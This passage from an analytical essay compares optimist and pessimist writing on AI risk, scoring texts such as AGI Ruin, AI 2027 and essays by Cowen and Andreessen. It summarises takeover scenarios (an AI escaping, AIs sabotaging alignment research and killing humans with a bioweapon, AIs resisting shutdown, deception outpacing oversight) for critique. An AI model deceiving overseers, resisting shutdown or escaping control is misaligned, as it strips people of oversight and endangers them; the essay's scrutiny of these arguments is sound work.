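In 2026 Narayanan put more emphasis on the exception. In a July talk at a machine-learning conference, published as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he said the framework is correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one that recursive self-improvement might cause. In September he commented on a chart in which Anthropic showed how much of its AI research it had automated. He didn't think the company was close to an intelligence explosion, but he wrote that human control could break down under full self-improvement, in which AI runs the whole process without people. He argued that full self-improvement would be a better target for regulation than the amount of computing power a developer uses. The 2025 essay had recommended that regulators concentrate on how people use AI. A rule against full self-improvement would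 instead restrict how companies develop it, so it extends the policy and addresses his critics' strongest point.

### Two optimists who take catastrophe seriously

Michael Nielsen, a scientist who worked on AI from 2011 to 2015, later began to doubt whether he should work on science and technology at all. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) asks whether someone will discover a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and simple set of instructions that would let an ordinary small group do catastrophic damage. He thinks this is likely eventually, and that superintelligent AI would bring it closer. Even a perfectly obedient AI could help a doomsday cult, so he would still be worried if Pope and Belrose were right about alignment.

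Nielsen says he won't make a detailed case for existential risk from AI, and refers readers elsewhere for arguments on both sides. He defines his terms, and describes his guess that superintelligence is most likely one to three decades away as "weakly held". He says recipes for ruin are likely, but calls this an opinion and suggests it comes from an intuition more common among physicists and chemists than among economists.

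Nielsen accepts that people can reasonably demand more than an intuition. Szilard and Einstein went to President Roosevelt with specific claims about which materials would undergo fission, and why. But Nielsen thinks "persuasion paradoxes" make it hard to argue this specifically about superintelligence. For example, if a human can describe a route to extinction in detail, finding it doesn't require superhuman intelligence. This explains why the evidence is missing but can't replace it, and a careless pessimist could use the same excuse for almost any claim.

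Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin published *My techno-optimism* in November 2023. The essay is about 10,000 words long and responds to Andreessen's manifesto, according to Fortune (2023). Buterin argues under one heading that delaying technology is very harmful, and under another that AI is different enough to deserve unusual care. He then proposes d/acc, in which the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised or differential. He wants to speed up technologies that protect people from other technologies, because companies that pursue only profit won't automatically choose them. In a later section he asks whether d/acc is compatible with a reader's existing philosophy, so he is looking for a policy that people can support for different reasons.

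D/acc still depends on the forecast that defenders will have enough time. After people noticed smog, acid rain and the hole in the ozone layer, they had years to deal with them. A catastrophe that killed everyone quickly would leave no time to develop a defence.

### What caution costs

Nielsen and Buterin published on their own websites, as do many of the writers who blend findings and recommendations, but they marked their opinions and gave their arguments separate headings. This shows that informal essays don't require blending the two. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is less clear evidence of this, because they had comments from an anonymous peer reviewer.

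A cautious writer may lose some readers. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025) opens by claiming that bold predictions are the best way to attract attention, and gives *AI 2027* as an example. Nielsen concedes that his essay is long and discursive, and that an ideal version for the public would be "much shorter and more focused". His earlier *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (2023) praises Buterin for combining ideas that people often consider opposed, such as going faster and maximising safety, but a position like that is harder to turn into a slogan.

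However, the cautious essays have found readers. The interviewer for 80,000 Hours said that Buterin's had, unusually, won praise both from people who wanted to speed up AI and from people who feared it. "AI as Normal Technology" became the most influential thing either of its authors had written, and in the late summer of 2025 the New York Times ran three opinion pieces that discussed it in depth. A year after it came out, *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026) still began with it. "AI as Normal Technology" owed some of this attention to luck, because it appeared two weeks after *AI 2027* and commentators paired the two. According to *Understanding AI as a social technology*, the columnist Ezra Klein used them to represent two different visions of the coming years.

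The clearer problem is that readers forget the qualifications. Narayanan and Kapoor say that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title, but they chose "AI as Normal Technology" to signal an alternative to the superintelligence view. Many readers took "normal" to mean mundane or predictable. Interest in the essay also surged after GPT-5 disappointed people in August 2025, although they had never claimed that AI would stop improving.

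## Do pessimist essays mix research and persuasion in the same way?

Pessimist writing varies as much as optimist writing does. Four of its best-known texts since 2022 are a list of arguments written for other researchers, a magazine article, a popular book and a forecast told as a story. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote the first two and co-wrote the third.

### "AGI Ruin"

Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin*, gives 43 numbered reasons for expecting AGI to kill everyone. He posted the list on LessWrong in June, half a year before ChatGPT came out, and calls it a "poorly organized list of individual rants". He assumes that readers already accept orthogonality, the idea that an AI of any intelligence can have almost any goal, and instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to gain power and to stop people switching it off.

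He is careful about what he claims. He doesn't think alignment is impossible, and says that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. His standard for success is also very low, since he would accept an AI powerful enough to save the world if it had less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

Yudkowsky's main argument is that alignment has to work on the "first critical try", which Mechanize's founders later disputed. He thinks careful developers can't just wait, because he expects five others to be able to destroy the world within two years of the first developer gaining that ability. He concludes that somebody has to use an aligned AI for a "pivotal act" that stops everyone else from building a dangerous one. His example, which he says he doesn't advocate, is burning all GPUs (the chips that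 developers use to train AI).

He also expects an AI's skills to carry over better than its motives. A false belief leads to failed predictions, which training corrects, but nothing similar corrects a wrong goal that happens to produce the right behaviour during training. His evidence is human evolution, the only process known to have produced general intelligence.

Yudkowsky offers little other data. He mentions AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that surpassed everything humans knew about the board game Go after about a day of playing against itself. This shows that human ability is not a limit in Go, which has exact rules and a clear winner. He also tells a short story in which an AI emails DNA sequences to a laboratory and persuades somebody to mix the proteins the laboratory sends back. This produces a swarm of tiny machines that kill everyone within the same second. He presents this as the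 least that a powerful AI could do, but his evidence that such machines are possible is an analysis he mentions without explaining.

Yudkowsky labels some of his guesses as guesses. He supposes, "being otherwise ignorant", that deception appears about midway through the alignment problems of superintelligence, so about half of them would appear only after it. Elsewhere he is less careful. He anticipates the objection about fine control that Mechanize's founders later made, but he predicts that people will "rationalize" their way to it, and he spends more words on their psychology than on the objection.

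The last few items of *AGI Ruin* are mostly about Yudkowsky himself. He says that AI safety is making no real progress, that he worked all this out unprompted, and that nobody else wrote the list. He doesn't ask for any law. One commenter thought that people misread the post as persuasion, when it was really a first draft of humanity's plan for saving the world. But a plan needs evidence at least as much as persuasive writing does. Another commenter said that many alignment researchers expect smaller disasters to come first, giving people more than one chance to learn. *AGI Ruin* doesn't refute that possibility, and the Mechanize founders later made it central to their case.

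### The article in Time

An open letter published on 29 March 2023 called for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, published in Time magazine the same day, Yudkowsky (2023) wrote that he had not signed the letter because it asked for too little.

Yudkowsky argues briefly in the article that AI took more than 60 years to reach its current abilities, and that making superhuman AI safe could take at least half as long. That would be at least 30 years, but his figure of half is a guess. He adds that if AI had to meet the engineering standards for a bridge, the whole field would have to close tomorrow. The comparison is fair if AI is as dangerous as he believes, which the article needs to establish.

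The demands are much more detailed. Yudkowsky wants an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. He wants governments to shut down all large GPU clusters, track every GPU sold, and limit computing power, lowering the limit over time. He also wants them to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike and to accept some risk of nuclear war. Between these demands and the closing appeal, he imagines that a child called Nina might live if governments did all this.

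One reader who discussed the article on the Effective Altruism Forum sent it to four friends who didn't work on AI. One friend couldn't see why an AI would want to kill everyone, but trusted the experts and favoured drastically slowing down. Another agreed that safeguards made sense but found the article overwrought and noticed missing steps in the argument. Four people are too few to generalise from, but the first friend's reaction shows that a reader can accept a conclusion without learning the reason for it.

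Another commenter wrote that the plan makes sense for someone who is more than 99% sure of doom, but is "absolutely insane" for someone who puts the risk below 20%. Suppose that a ban would halve the risk of extinction but add 10 percentage points to the risk of nuclear war, and that the two disasters are equally bad. If the risk of extinction is 99%, the ban removes 49.5 points and is easily worth it, but if the risk is 15%, the ban removes only 7.5 points and makes things worse. Yudkowsky says both that he is nearly certain of doom and that he would accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent it, so his demand mostly follows from what he says. But he gives readers almost no way to check his near-certainty.

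The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he works, later said openly that it wanted to persuade people. In its 2024 communications strategy, MIRI gave its objective as convincing the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. This disclosure is useful because readers can know the purpose of MIRI's later work, although they still have to work out which of its claims are findings.

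### If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published their book in September 2025. The first part contains most of the argument and reuses the evolution analogy. Evolution gave people a taste for sugar because sugar supplied energy, but people then invented sucralose, which tastes sweet and supplies almost no energy. They argue that a superintelligence with equally unexpected tastes would use the world's resources to satisfy them, and humans would die as a side effect.

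The second part is an openly fictional story in which a company trains an AI called Sable, which escapes and eventually causes human extinction. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the details are only one possibility, and that the ending is easier to predict than the route. That can be true, just as you can be sure of losing to a chess champion without knowing any of the moves in advance. But you also know that the champion is trying to beat you, and the optimists dispute whether a superintelligence would be trying to do anything against us.

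The book's third part calls for a ban on developing superintelligence and suggests that nobody should be allowed to keep more than eight of the most advanced GPUs of 2024 without monitoring. The data is mostly cases of existing chatbots behaving badly, many of them in the online appendix that Mechanize's founders criticised. The book is easier to assess than the Time article because it separates the fiction from the argument, but both present extinction as close to certain.

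### A story with a spreadsheet

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional company called OpenBrain, whose AIs speed up its research. China steals one of them. Later in 2027, after signs that the AIs are sabotaging alignment research, a committee must decide whether to slow down. In one ending it votes to keep racing, the company has superintelligence by the end of the year, and the AIs kill almost everybody with a biological weapon in 2030. In the other, a delay of a few months is enough to make the American AIs safe. The website adds graphs, a panel of changing statistics and five research supplements, with code for the forecasts. The story lists no demands, but it is unlikely to leave a reader in favour of racing.

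Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, led AI 2027. He and his colleagues say on the site that the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts "in an engaging style". Eli Lifland, another of the writers, explained in an interview why they chose a story (*50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Filan, 2026). He said that nobody else had worked through a plausible scenario from beginning to end, and that a concrete one gives critics something definite to disagree with. He also said that a story feels "more pressing or real" to a wide audience than an abstract argument. The journalist Jasmine Sun introduced her interview with Kokotajlo as a conversation about using scenarios for both "truth-seeking and advocacy", which seems right.

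The forecasts are less closely connected to the story than they appear on the website. Lifland told Filan that the estimates of computing power went more or less straight into the story. The forecast of when superhuman AI would arrive came later, and moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work, so that forecast mainly explained the writers' reasoning rather than generating the plot.

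They were also less sure of the ending than readers might think. Lifland recalls giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals the AIs have in the story. He puts the chance that a misaligned AI would kill all humans below 50%, and says many of his co-writers were close to 50% at the time. If the two are independent, the chance that a misaligned AI has those goals and also kills everyone is at most about 0.2 × 0.5, or 10%. Any detailed story is unlikely for the same reason, and Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the real future would probably be quite different. The writers added a second ending partly to avoid seeming more confident than they were.

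### A stranger checks the code

In June 2025 the blogger titotal, a computational physicist, published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, a long examination of one of the supplements. By then almost a million people had visited the AI 2027 website. The critique concentrates on the forecast for the "superhuman coder", an AI that can do an AI researcher's coding 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply.

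The forecast uses measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR takes tasks of different lengths, measured by how long they take a skilled human, and finds the length at which a model succeeds in a given share of attempts. This length is the model's time horizon. *AI 2027* started from a horizon of 15 minutes at 80% success, which doubled in 4.5 months. In one version of the model, which got about 40% of the probability, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The time needed for n doublings is then

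4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9^(n−1)) = 45 × (1 − 0.9^n) months.

Ten doublings take about 29 months instead of 45, and twenty take about 40 instead of 90. As the number of doublings grows, the total time approaches 45 months but never passes it, so the horizon becomes infinite in less than four years. This would happen even if AI started with a horizon of a nanosecond. A Reddit user ran the code with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds, and the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035.

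A curve like this may be reasonable for a short period, but it needs a strong justification, and titotal found very little. One of the supplement's arguments for it was that companies had begun to release models sooner after training them. Titotal pointed out that this would make recent progress look faster than it was, so it counts against the curve. Lifland agreed to remove the argument.

The forecast had other problems. The supplement described fitting a curve to scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, but the simulation used dates the forecasters had chosen themselves. A graph on the website, which Alexander shared as the prediction of *AI 2027*, didn't come from the model. Lifland said it was meant to give a rough sense of the forecast, and later agreed that it wasn't representative. titotal also drew six curves that each arguably fit METR's data if you explain away some of the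 points. Their dates for the superhuman coder ranged from less than a year away to never.

The most relevant objection here is about presentation. In titotal's view, rough models and science fiction are both fine, but "treating shoddy toy models as rigorous research", attaching them to a short story and promoting the result on podcasts is not. This is an accusation of mixing research with persuasion, and the graph is good evidence for it.

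The *AI 2027* team paid titotal $500. *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* admits several mistakes but rejects most of the criticisms. Correcting everything that titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, had found in the simpler model moved Lifland's median date for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029. It also lowered the chance of one by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. Fixing the one bug that titotal had directly exposed accounted for nine months of the 27-month delay.

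They still defend publishing such models, because the alternative is "vibes", and compare their scenario to the war games that armies run about Taiwan. They now also think that accelerating growth in the time horizon deserves more weight than they gave it. They argue that long tasks mostly need the same few skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so an AI that can manage a year's work may need to learn little more to manage two. This argument supports expecting some acceleration, but it doesn't support the specific figure of 10% per doubling.

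This was real review, in some ways better than a journal's. titotal ran the code, had the writers check the draft critique for errors, and corrected a mistaken accusation about the RE-Bench dates after finding them in a table. Mowshowitz, in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, praised the critique as the right way to criticise, though he objected to the word "bad" in its title. In *The practical value of flawed models*, a reader who had already experimented with the code admits missing many of the problems. But the review came after the story had spread, and the faults had got through even though, according to the writers, hundreds of people had commented on drafts.

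### Eight texts and six questions

The table applies the six-question test to four pairs of texts. A question mark shows a doubtful judgement, and "n/a" means the text makes no clear recommendation.

| Question | Optimist or accelerationist text | Pessimist text |
|---|---|---|
| Technical arguments | "AI is easy to control" | *AGI Ruin* |
| 1. Kinds of claim kept apart | No?: facts about training run into forecasts about superhuman AI | No: the record in Go and guesses about nanotechnology get the same tone |
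| 2. Checkable evidence | No: nobody can yet check whether control passes to superhuman AI | No: one evolutionary precedent carries most of the weight |
| 3. Strongest objection answered | No?: it discusses secret plots but postpones the main pessimist arguments | No?: it raises the objection about gradient descent, then mostly psychologises |
| 4. What would change their mind | No: no observation would raise the 1% | No?: a counterexample could refute single items, but not the whole |
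| 5. Demand follows | n/a?: Belrose's policy case is in another essay | n/a: it laments the lack of a plan but proposes no law |
| 6. Interests disclosed | Yes?: the website's name announces the cause | Yes: he names his institute and his 21 years in the field |
| Calls to the public | Andreessen's June essay | Yudkowsky in Time |
| 1. Kinds of claim kept apart | No?: the demands have their own section, but forecasts sound like findings | No?: a sentence introduces the demands, but forecasts sound like findings |
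| 2. Checkable evidence | No: a definition of AI replaces evidence about its behaviour | No: it asserts that everyone will die |
| 3. Strongest objection answered | No: he answers fear of a living machine, not of a badly trained one | No: he answers people who want a short pause, not people who expect success |
| 4. What would change their mind | No: he asks opponents for a test and offers none | No: the ban is indefinite, with no condition for ending it |
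| 5. Demand follows | No: racing China must not make AI less safe, which he doesn't show | Yes?: he states the certainty and the price, but not why a ban would last |
| 6. Interests disclosed | No?: he asks who gains from rules, but not what he gains without them | Yes: a note gives his job and institute |
| A book and its critics | *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* | *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* |
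| 1. Kinds of claim kept apart | No?: a reply to one book becomes advice on policy in general | Yes?: argument, fiction and demands have separate parts |
| 2. Checkable evidence | Yes?: it says the book lacks evidence, and readers can open the book | No: its examples come from systems too weak to settle the matter |
| 3. Strongest objection answered | Yes?: it answers the "first try" argument, but from an extreme book | Yes?: the online material answers many objections |
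| 4. What would change their mind | No: it names no result that would defeat its own forecast | No?: the decisive evidence would come too late to use |
| 5. Demand follows | No?: defeating this book wouldn't make milder rules unnecessary | Yes?: a ban follows from near-certain death, if countries can enforce it |
| 6. Interests disclosed | No?: it mentions "our work" but not the customers | Yes: both men say where they work |
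| Long studies of the future | "AI as Normal Technology" | *AI 2027* |
| 1. Kinds of claim kept apart | Yes: it announces a description, a prediction and a prescription | No?: the supplements are separate, but a public graph came from no model |
| 2. Checkable evidence | Yes?: readers can check the history, though not its relevance to AI labs | Yes?: the code is public, and a reader found its faults |
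| 3. Strongest objection answered | No: it states a worldview and leaves objections aside | No?: the models allow slower progress, but the story has no room for debate |
| 4. What would change their mind | Yes?: two predictions can fail, though a later guide weakens the thesis | Yes: it has dated events, and its writers paid people to find errors |
| 5. Demand follows | Yes: it sorts policies by what happens if the forecast is wrong | n/a?: it sets out two endings and no programme |
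| 6. Interests disclosed | Yes: the byline gives their academic posts | Yes: the biographies include past jobs at OpenAI and in advocacy |

### Does the kind of text matter more than the side?

The optimist and accelerationist texts get 8 "yes" answers, and the pessimist texts get 10. Since 25 of the 48 judgements are doubtful, this difference is no reason to think that either side mixes research and persuasion more.

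The differences between kinds are larger. The technical arguments get 2 "yes" answers in total, the calls to the public 2, the book and its critics 6, and the long studies 8. Yudkowsky's beliefs hardly changed between 2022 and 2025, but his list gets 1, his article 2 and the book he wrote with Soares 4. A book has much more room than a magazine article to separate a story from an argument.

The table is consistent with the idea that a text's kind predicts blending better than its side does, but it can't establish this. Within the four pairs, the numbers of "yes" answers differ by 0, 2, 2 and 2, a total of 6. Of the 24 ways to match the four optimist texts with the four pessimist ones, 10 give a total of 6 or less, so pairs chosen at random would be at least this similar about 42% of the time.

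The sides differ most on disclosure. All four pessimist texts pass question 6, but only two of the others do. Andreessen and Mechanize account for the whole difference, so it may reflect selling or investing in AI rather than optimism. The pessimists also do better on question 5, but this is less to their credit. It is easy to be consistent if you are nearly certain that everyone will die, because almost any measure to prevent it follows. Justifying that certainty is harder, and none of Yudkowsky's three texts passes question 2.

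Only the two long studies pass question 4. They are also the only two that contain predictions specific enough for critics to challenge, so titotal could move a forecast by months. Nobody could do that to the Time article or Andreessen's essay, because neither contains a number that correcting an error would change.

One reader chose these eight texts by hand and scored them knowing who had written each one. Another reader could easily change a dozen answers. Three of the four pessimist texts are by Yudkowsky, so the right-hand column reflects his writing more than that of pessimists in general, many of whom are less certain than he is. The pairs also aren't exact matches, since a blog post has far less space than the book it attacks. And the test counts every "no" equally, although a missing premise matters more when a text calls for an airstrike than when it calls for an incident report.

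A better study would draw essays at random from both sides, remove the writers' names, and have several people with different views score them independently. Summerfield and colleagues examined experiments on scheming, and a group of philosophers examined whether popular arguments against existential risk work. Neither group scored essays from both sides on how they mix research and persuasion, so their results can't confirm or correct the table.

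## Do critics who demand peer review and testable claims ask them of optimists?

Some critics who ask pessimists for models, peer review or testable claims also write optimist or accelerationist essays, so we can check whether they apply the standard to both sides. Tyler Cowen, Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado each make a reasonable request of pessimists that they don't fully meet themselves.

### Cowen asks for a model

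Tyler Cowen is an economist at George Mason University and co-writes Marginal Revolution. His post *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (Cowen, 2023) announced an EconTalk podcast interview in which he argued that people worried about AI risk needed a more convincing case. He said he had asked many well-informed people for "any actual mathematical model" of how AI would end the world, and that nobody had made one in 20 years of discussion. With COVID and climate change, he said, you can look at models, decide whether you like them, and test them against data. He said pessimists about AI had instead written very long pieces online, and told them, "Show us your models," in a passage quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum post *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk*.

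In a November 2023 Bloomberg column, which Advisor Perspectives republished, he also faulted the pessimists for having no "extensive body of peer-reviewed research" behind them, and said that in another context people might call this pseudo-science.

Cowen had published his own view that March in a blog essay that The Free Press later reprinted. In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, Cowen (2023) urged Americans to "take the plunge". The essay contains no model and was not peer reviewed. Its evidence is mostly a comparison with fire and the printing press, which people were right to adopt even though nobody foresaw their effects. The November column is more striking because Cowen demands peer review and lapses from that standard in the same text. He writes that AI is more likely to lower the total existential risk than to raise it, since better science would help against the other dangers.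 Two paragraphs later he grants that nobody has a scientific way of measuring whether the total goes up or down.

Cowen was also partly wrong about the models. By 2023 the researcher Ajeya Cotra had estimated when computers would be powerful enough to train an AI with human abilities, and Tom Davidson had modelled how fast progress would go after that. Cowen could fairly answer that both models end with a transformed economy rather than a catastrophe. Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI does model a catastrophe, by breaking the route to it into six steps and multiplying together the chance of each step given the ones before it. But the result depends heavily on the inputs. Six steps at 60% each come to 0.6^6, or about 5%, while six steps at 80% each come to 26%, and there is no data set to show whether 60% or 80% is right.

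One commenter under the forum post had built a simulation in which alignment improves at first, then collapses once the AI's skill at deception exceeds people's ability to oversee it. The commenter sent it to Cowen and reports that Cowen thought it was cool but not evidence, which the commenter accepted. Another commenter thought that any mathematical model at this stage would be a "pretense of knowledge", even more sterile than the argument over whether the risk is 1%, 10% or 99%. The phrase comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, whose scepticism about forecasting Cowen invokes in the March essay. It is hard to see how someone could believe that nobody can foresee these futures and still think the pessimists should have produced a mathematical model of them.

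Cowen's third test is the market. If traders expected AI to end the world, he says, some would bet on turmoil and against shares, because they would probably have time to enjoy the winnings. Prices show no sign of this, and the pessimists he asks have almost never changed their investments. This is a real test, and unlike the others it doesn't depend on who reviews the work. Its weakness is that traders may not have time to use their winnings. Suppose the chance of extinction is 10%, and in one in five of those cases markets fall early enough for money to still be useful. A bet on doom then pays off in only 2% of cases, so even perfectly informed traders would not move prices nearly as much as a 10% risk suggests.

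### "Therefore, it'll be fine"

Scott Alexander answered the March essay in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to argue that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. Alexander estimates a 33% chance of extinction from AI, so he thinks things will probably be fine, but he denies that uncertainty is a reason to think so.

He tries three ways of repairing the argument and tests them on a hypothetical case in which astronomers spot a 100-mile-long alien starship heading for Earth.

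Perhaps Cowen means that things very rarely wipe out humanity, so the chance should stay near zero until somebody proves otherwise. But nobody has a record of alien starships on which to base an estimate. For AI, an optimist can cite a hundred or so major inventions that did not wipe out humanity, which gives a risk near 0%. A pessimist can cite about a dozen times when a more intelligent human species replaced an older one, which gives a risk near 100%. Choosing between these records takes the kind of argument that using a record was meant to replace.

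Cowen writes that "all the possibilities are distant", perhaps meaning that extinction is one of very many possible futures, so each must be unlikely. But if an alien ship were approaching Earth, its crew might be traders, missionaries or scientists, and listing more kinds of harmless aliens wouldn't make the ship any safer.

Or perhaps Cowen thinks a claim without proof has a probability of zero. Alexander recalls that in early 2020, before anyone had studied the question, some doctors said there was no evidence that the new coronavirus spread between people.

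Alexander then reasonably asks Cowen for a number, because "distant possibility" could mean 1% or 33%. His claim that someone with total uncertainty about a statement should give it 50% is weaker. That is the principle of indifference, which Belrose and Pope attacked in the counting argument, and which Alexander himself has just rejected in the long list of aliens. He also doesn't derive his 33% in the post, saying only that he has thought about the question a lot.

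Alexander's reply also leaves out Cowen's best argument, which is about the alternatives to going ahead with AI. Cowen says that Americans have lived through an unusually calm period, with their country dominant and technology changing slowly, and that this is ending whatever they do about AI. Stopping AI therefore wouldn't bring back the calm, and may just leave America with a Chinese version of the alignment problem, since he sees no prospect of international agreement when governments can't even revive the World Trade Organization. He also supports work on alignment and has paid for some of it through his grant programme, Emergent Ventures. Somebody who had no idea whether AI would be safe could accept all of this and still want America to go ahead, so Alexander's two-step summary isn't quite what Cowen wrote.

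The defence creates a problem for Cowen, though. He claims that the calm will end soon, that no treaty is possible, and that the good will considerably outweigh the bad. These are all medium-term forecasts, and in the same essay he says that nobody, including Yudkowsky and Altman, can make such forecasts about a radical technology.

In *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked on alignment at OpenAI, tries to address Cowen's complaint that Alexander and Mowshowitz had offered no historical analysis and hadn't dealt with China. He agrees that the United States must stay ahead of China, but points to Cold War false alarms, including one caused by geese, that nearly led the United States to launch its missiles. He argues that a country building an extremely powerful weapon needs to be sure it can control it, and that AI researchers can't yet promise that.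 He puts the risk of existential catastrophe at about 5% over 20 years. He also recalls that a year earlier Cowen had said forecasts of early AGI made his head hurt, and that Cowen had then gracefully changed his mind about AI's importance. Because that earlier claim of unpredictability had failed, Aschenbrenner was less impressed by Cowen's next one.

*Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn*, a LessWrong discussion, contains a related objection. Engineers can say that a particular reactor design is likely to melt down without knowing what nuclear power will do to civilisation. Many of the pessimists' claims are similarly about what a training method produces, so Cowen would have to look at the method to dismiss them, not just point out that nobody foresaw the effects of the printing press.

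### Andreessen's questions, put to Andreessen

In his June 2023 essay on a16z's website, Andreessen asks the pessimists, "What is the testable hypothesis? What would falsify the hypothesis?" He also asks how anyone would know that AI was getting into a danger zone. These are good questions, and a pessimist who can't answer them should worry about that.

In the same essay, Andreessen predicts that every child will have an infinitely patient AI tutor, productivity growth will accelerate dramatically, the arts will enter a golden age, and deaths in war will fall dramatically. Statisticians can measure some of these, such as war deaths and output per hour, but he gives no dates or amounts, so no particular year's figures could show him wrong. He also attaches conditions, saying that AI will do all this "if we let it" and that jobs and wages will boom if AI can spread freely and the market can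 function normally. Every country has some regulation, so if the boom doesn't come, people can always blame the government.

His claim about jobs meets this standard better than his other claims do. He writes that technology "doesn't destroy jobs and never will", which a long rise in unemployment could refute. People predicted mass unemployment from outsourcing in the 2000s and from automation in the 2010s, but in late 2019 the world had more jobs at higher wages than ever before. That is the kind of evidence he asks for, though it concerns machines that could do only part of human work.

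The claim he should have tested is that AI won't kill anyone, since he accuses his opponents of not testing whether it will. He argues that AI has no goals because it isn't alive, but he doesn't say which of two things he means. He may mean that AI systems will never act against their makers' instructions in pursuit of some result, which experiments could disprove. Or he may mean only that such a system wouldn't really want anything, however it behaved. No experiment could disprove that, and it wouldn't be reassuring even if true.

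In his reply to Cowen, Aschenbrenner answers the question about danger zones by proposing that independent auditors test each powerful model before release, to see whether it could help build a biological weapon or survive and copy itself on the internet on its own. If it could do either, the company wouldn't release it until it had passed safety checks. Such tests can miss things, but they define what counts as a danger zone.

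### Casado and marginal risk

In late 2024 the governor of California, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of large AI models, saying that the state's approach must rest on empirical evidence. Soon afterwards Martin Casado, a general partner at Andreessen's firm, welcomed the veto in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (2024). He proposed a general rule that governments should go beyond existing law only "once we understand the marginal risks of AI relative to existing computer systems". Marginal risk is the extra danger that a new technology adds, so a chatbot that repeats a poison recipe adds little if a would-be poisoner can already find the recipe with a search engine.

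The concept is useful, and Casado has two decent examples of false alarms. In 2019 many people agreed that OpenAI's GPT-2 was too dangerous to release. Much more powerful models have since been in use for years, and he says they have had minimal effects on security threats. People also expected faked videos to distort the 2024 American election, but he knows of no meaningful case.

He then writes that "AI appears to be tremendously safe". His evidence is that some cars now drive more safely than people and some programs diagnose better than doctors. He cites no study for either comparison. These are also specialised systems, while the laws he opposes cover general-purpose models. A good driving record for one kind of AI is very weak evidence about whether another kind can help somebody attack a power grid. By his own rule, he should have asked what the general models add, in benefit and in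 harm, compared with the software people already had.

The rule also sets different standards for risks and benefits. Casado wants governments to wait until somebody understands AI's marginal risk, but he doesn't want investors to wait until somebody understands its marginal benefit. He suggests that the best policy may be to "invest aggressively", partly because of AI's "tremendous potential". When evidence is missing, he counts the possible benefits but not the possible harms. He did publish the piece in Fortune under a byline that names his firm, so readers could see his affiliation.

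### When neither theory is testable against the other

Pessimists have a reply to the demand for falsifiable claims, which is that it applies equally to their opponents. Suppose that a pessimist and an optimist expect exactly the same things to happen until the day of the catastrophe. AI gets steadily more capable, companies earn more money from it, and the systems mostly behave. On the last day, one expects everyone to die and the other doesn't. Nothing that happens before then can favour either of them. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence, makes this exact:

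odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence if the pessimist is right) / P(evidence if the optimist is right).

If the optimist's and the pessimist's theories give every observation the same probability, no observation can change the odds between them. Each side can then complain that the other's theory is unfalsifiable. Each theory may still be testable against a third, such as the view that AI progress is about to stop.

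Suppose engineers are filling a reservoir behind a new dam, and the water rises a metre a day. Ada says the dam will burst when the water reaches 40 metres, and Ben says it will hold. After 39 days the water has risen on schedule and the dam is intact. Both of them expected this, so neither can count it as evidence against the other.

But an engineer would ask Ada why she expects the dam to burst. If Ada thinks the concrete is weak, she should expect cracks by the time the water reaches 30 metres. Suppose cracks would appear in 80% of weak dams and 20% of sound ones, and the engineer starts with a 50% probability of a burst. Finding cracks would raise that to 80%, and finding none would lower it to 20%. This also tests Ben's theory that the concrete is sound.

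The two sides are equally hard to test only when they make predictions without giving reasons. Once they give reasons, those reasons usually have conflicting implications that people can check in advance. Someone who is 99% sure of doom, or of safety, because of a deep theory of intelligence ought to be able to derive some unusual predictions from it that can be checked early. If the theory yields none, there is reason to doubt the 99%. Pope and Belrose gave a reason that researchers can test, that gradient descent tends to remove a secret plot, whereas Andreessen's definition of AI has no testable consequence of this kind.

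The LessWrong post *OpenAI could help X-risk by wagering itself* suggests that OpenAI look for a testable claim on which optimists and MIRI disagree, and publicly promise that it can control its AI in that respect, in terms that would make a failure impossible to deny. The writer proposes this partly in the hope that a spectacular failure would alarm the public enough to permit extreme measures, but it would still be a good test. If the company passed, it would deserve some credit, including from any pessimist who had proposed the test.

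### Who has to prove it?

An optimist can accept the symmetry and reply that the more surprising claim needs better evidence. People have predicted the end of the world many times and have always been wrong. Anyone who sold all their possessions whenever a prophet sounded confident would have done so for nothing. In Bayes' rule, this argument is about the odds before the evidence. If those odds are very low and the evidence can't move them, they stay very low.

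This is a better argument than the demand for falsifiability, and it explains why most people are right to ignore most prophets without studying their books. But it less clearly favours the optimists here. Extinction by technology would be unprecedented, but so would building machines that outthink people at everything and keeping them under control permanently. Which seems more surprising depends on what you compare it with, and the possible comparisons differ widely, as Alexander's examples of inventions and extinct human species show.

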